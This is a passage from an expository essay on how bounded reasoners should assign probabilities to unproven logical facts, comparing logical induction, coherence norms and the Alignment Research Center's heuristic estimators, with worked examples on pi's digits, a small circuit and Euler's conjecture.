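The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has built on Hacking's idea, with rules for what a reasoner should believe while it is ignorant of some logical facts and how it should change its beliefs when it learns one. Learning a logical fact can then work like learning that it rained. Suppose a partial calculation shows that the digit is odd. The reasoner had given this a probability of 50%, so its probability for a 7 rises from 10% to 0.1/0.5 = 20%. Pettigrew still thinks that a reasoner without limits should be logically omniscient.

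Eells complained that Hacking's standard excuses people who never draw obvious conclusions from what they know. Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias Skipper offer a way to meet this complaint by making what a reasoner is required to believe depend on what it can infer with its limited resources. For example, someone who knows p and knows that p implies q is one step from q, so they can't plead ignorance of it, but they could for a statement a million steps away. The steps have to be counted from a fixed starting point, though. Otherwise, each newly required belief would bring more statements within one step, and the requirement would grow until it included every theorem.

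Garrabrant and colleagues object that such proposals, like Good's, don't settle what to believe before a proof is found. Suppose a reasoner gives every remote digit of pi a 91% chance of being a 7 and a 1% chance of being each of the other digits. These probabilities add up to 100%, and the reasoner can update correctly each time it computes a digit. If it treats the digits as independent, it can forever give the next one a 91% chance of being a 7. A trader who keeps selling it 91-cent tickets that pay $1 if the next digit is a 7 gains 81 cents per ticket on average, but nothing in the logic the reasoner knows rules out its beliefs.

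The market in *Bounded Oracle Induction* already combines the two approaches. A designer can therefore require both coherence with known logic now and resistance to exploitation in the long run. Even together, these requirements barely constrain the reasoner's beliefs about the first few remote digits.

### Judging a reasoner by the arguments it has

A mathematician can justify giving a remote digit a 10% chance of being a 7 by arguing that there are ten possible values and that they know of no reason to favour any of them. They don't need to lose money on thousands of digits first. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ask whether a program could evaluate arguments like this one.

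A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and it shows nothing about whether the statement is true unless the proof is valid. Christiano and colleagues propose a heuristic estimator, which takes a quantity and a set of arguments and always returns a best estimate. If the arguments give no reason to think two events are related, the estimator should treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities. It should change the estimate when someone points out a connection.

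One of their examples is a small circuit that reads three bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Condition A holds if the first and third bits differ and at least one of the first two bits is 1. Condition B holds if the first and third bits differ and at least one of the last two bits is 1. The circuit outputs 1 if exactly one of the conditions holds. The estimate of how often this happens depends on which arguments the estimator has:

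| What the estimator takes into account | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No connections, so A and B each have probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 | 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 | 47% |
| A and B both require the first and third bits to differ | 1/2 × (2 × 3/4 × 1/4) | 19% |
| If those bits differ, exactly one condition holds when the middle bit is 0 | 1/2 × 1/2 | 25% |

The last figure is exact, since the circuit outputs 1 for two of the eight possible inputs. The estimate of 47% was wrong but reasonable for someone who hadn't noticed that the conditions overlap. Under this approach, a reasoner is at fault if it has been shown the overlap and still answers 47%.

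Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, its estimates should agree with any proof it is given, and repeating an argument shouldn't change its estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best attempt often produced estimated probabilities below 0 or above 1.

Christiano and colleagues also explain how their approach differs from logical induction. A logical inductor wouldn't change its prices just because someone had found a good heuristic argument. It would learn to rely on such arguments only after they had led to good predictions. Christiano and colleagues call this inductive reasoning and want to formalise deductive reasoning, which works forwards from the definition of a quantity to an estimate of its value.

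The difference can be large. Suppose a reasoner has to estimate the sum of a million unknown digits, and the first thousand it computes, chosen at random, are all 7s. A purely deductive estimator replaces its guess of 4.5 with 7 for each of those thousand digits and keeps 4.5 for the rest, so its estimate rises from 4,500,000 to 4,502,500. An inductive reasoner concludes that something is making the digits 7s and expects a total close to 7,000,000. The inductive answer is obviously better here. Christiano and colleagues agree that realistic reasoning needs both kinds, but they think researchers have done less to formalise the deductive kind.

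### How reliable heuristic arguments are

Two old problems about powers show how well the presumption of independence can work and how badly it can fail. In 1769, Leonhard Euler conjectured that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^4 + b^4 + c^4 = d^4$. One can estimate the number of solutions by treating "is a sum of three fourth powers" and "is a fourth power" as independent. This predicts infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly. Euler's conjecture survived until 1988, when mathematicians found solutions, the smallest of which is

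$$95800^4 + 217519^4 + 414560^4 = 422481^4.$$

The same method implies that $a^3 + b^3 = c^3$ almost certainly has a solution, although Fermat's last theorem rules this out. A search up to a million finds none, an outcome that had only about a 5% chance under the method. The presumption of independence fails because one solution would generate infinitely many others by an algebraic formula, and every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Accounting for this and the failed search lowers the estimate from 100% to 0.

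A logical inductor should never be 100% confident of a statement that may turn out to be false. Anyone who had treated the 100% estimate as a betting price would have risked a dollar for no possible gain. But Christiano and colleagues don't intend their estimates as betting prices. Their estimates include the chance of a coincidence, given the arguments found so far, but not the chance that someone will find a new argument. So a reasoner who has to bet still needs a way to decide how much to trust the estimate.

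Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) looked for a better standard in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. They consider the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}$, $\sqrt{102}$, and so on through $\sqrt{120}$. With no digits computed, the natural estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty digits are proved, the estimate equals the true sum, 78. The first proof therefore moved the estimate away from the truth, although the update was correct.

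Even a good estimator can't improve at every step, so they suggest that it should at least be unable to predict its own errors. If it expected the next proof to raise its estimate, it should have raised the estimate already. One way to formalise this is to require the estimator's guess about its later estimate to equal its current estimate. But an estimator could satisfy that requirement merely by recognising questions about its later estimates and repeating its current answer.

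They also tried requiring the errors to average out over many similar problems. If Y is the quantity, G is the estimate and X is some easily computed number that might help to predict the error, the requirement is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - G)\,X\big] = 0.$$

This requirement is very close to a betting test. A trader who buys X shares of Y at price G gains (Y − G) × X, so the requirement is that this trader breaks even on average. Logical induction gives the reasoner unlimited time to learn to avoid such losses, but here the estimator must avoid them from the start.

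That is difficult even for simple problems. In one case, Christiano and colleagues proved that calculating a suitable estimate from a simple formula is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle, which nobody knows how to do quickly. In another, an estimator that met the requirement sometimes gave negative estimates for a quantity that had to be positive. They concluded that this approach is unlikely to succeed.

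More recently, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) made progress on a narrower problem, estimating the average output of a neural network with random weights. The usual method runs the network on many random inputs and averages the results. The paper's method runs no inputs through the network. It starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes the averages, the correlations and some more complicated statistics. It builds on the attempt that Christiano, Neyman and Xu had considered inadequate as a general estimator.

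Wu and colleagues prove that, for a simplified kind of network with a fixed depth, their best method eventually needs less computation than sampling for the same accuracy, by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments on a more standard kind of network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, their method outperformed sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was greatest for rare events, which random samples seldom include.

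So deductive estimates can be useful even when experiments are possible. But these networks have random weights, so they contain few hidden connections of the kind that ruined the estimate for cubes. The method is also a specialised algorithm and doesn't provide a general way to weigh arguments.

### What the disagreement is about

The defenders of these views disagree partly about whether a standard has to guide a reasoner's current beliefs. Bradley's norms, coherence with known logic and heuristic estimators are all meant to apply to those beliefs. The logical induction criterion can't guide them, because a reasoner can't check whether it will meet the criterion. It can still guide a designer, who chooses an algorithm once and can prove that its prices will meet the criterion. That may be enough for someone who thinks of rationality as a property of well-designed systems, but it won't be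 enough for someone who wants advice about a particular belief.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a belief is bad because it is inaccurate or because someone can exploit it. Many think the fault in incoherent beliefs is that other beliefs would be closer to the truth whatever the truth turned out to be, and that a Dutch book is a symptom of this. For limited reasoners, the choice seems to matter less than it first appears. Logical induction requires that no fast program keep winning money from the reasoner, and one can similarly require that no fast program make the reasoner's beliefs more accurate in the long run, as Kosoy's optimal estimators do. Neither standard requires omniscience, because both consider only fast programs.

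The hardest question to settle is whether we can judge beliefs apart from their use. The agent that always takes $5 instead of $10 has beliefs that no fast trader can exploit, although its low estimate for the $10 costs it $5 a day. One can say that its beliefs are rational and it only fails to explore, or that an estimate is irrational if acting on it keeps the agent from ever discovering the error. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer avoid the question by judging an agent's choices directly.

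Heuristic estimators separate belief from use even more sharply, because they don't choose which arguments to consider. Suppose a salesman offers a contract that pays the sum of the twenty digits in dollars, and proves the values of only those digits that are 5 or higher. Each proof is valid and raises the estimate further above 90, although the contract is worth $78. A buyer who knows how the salesman chose the proofs should pay less than the estimate, even though the estimator has used every argument correctly.
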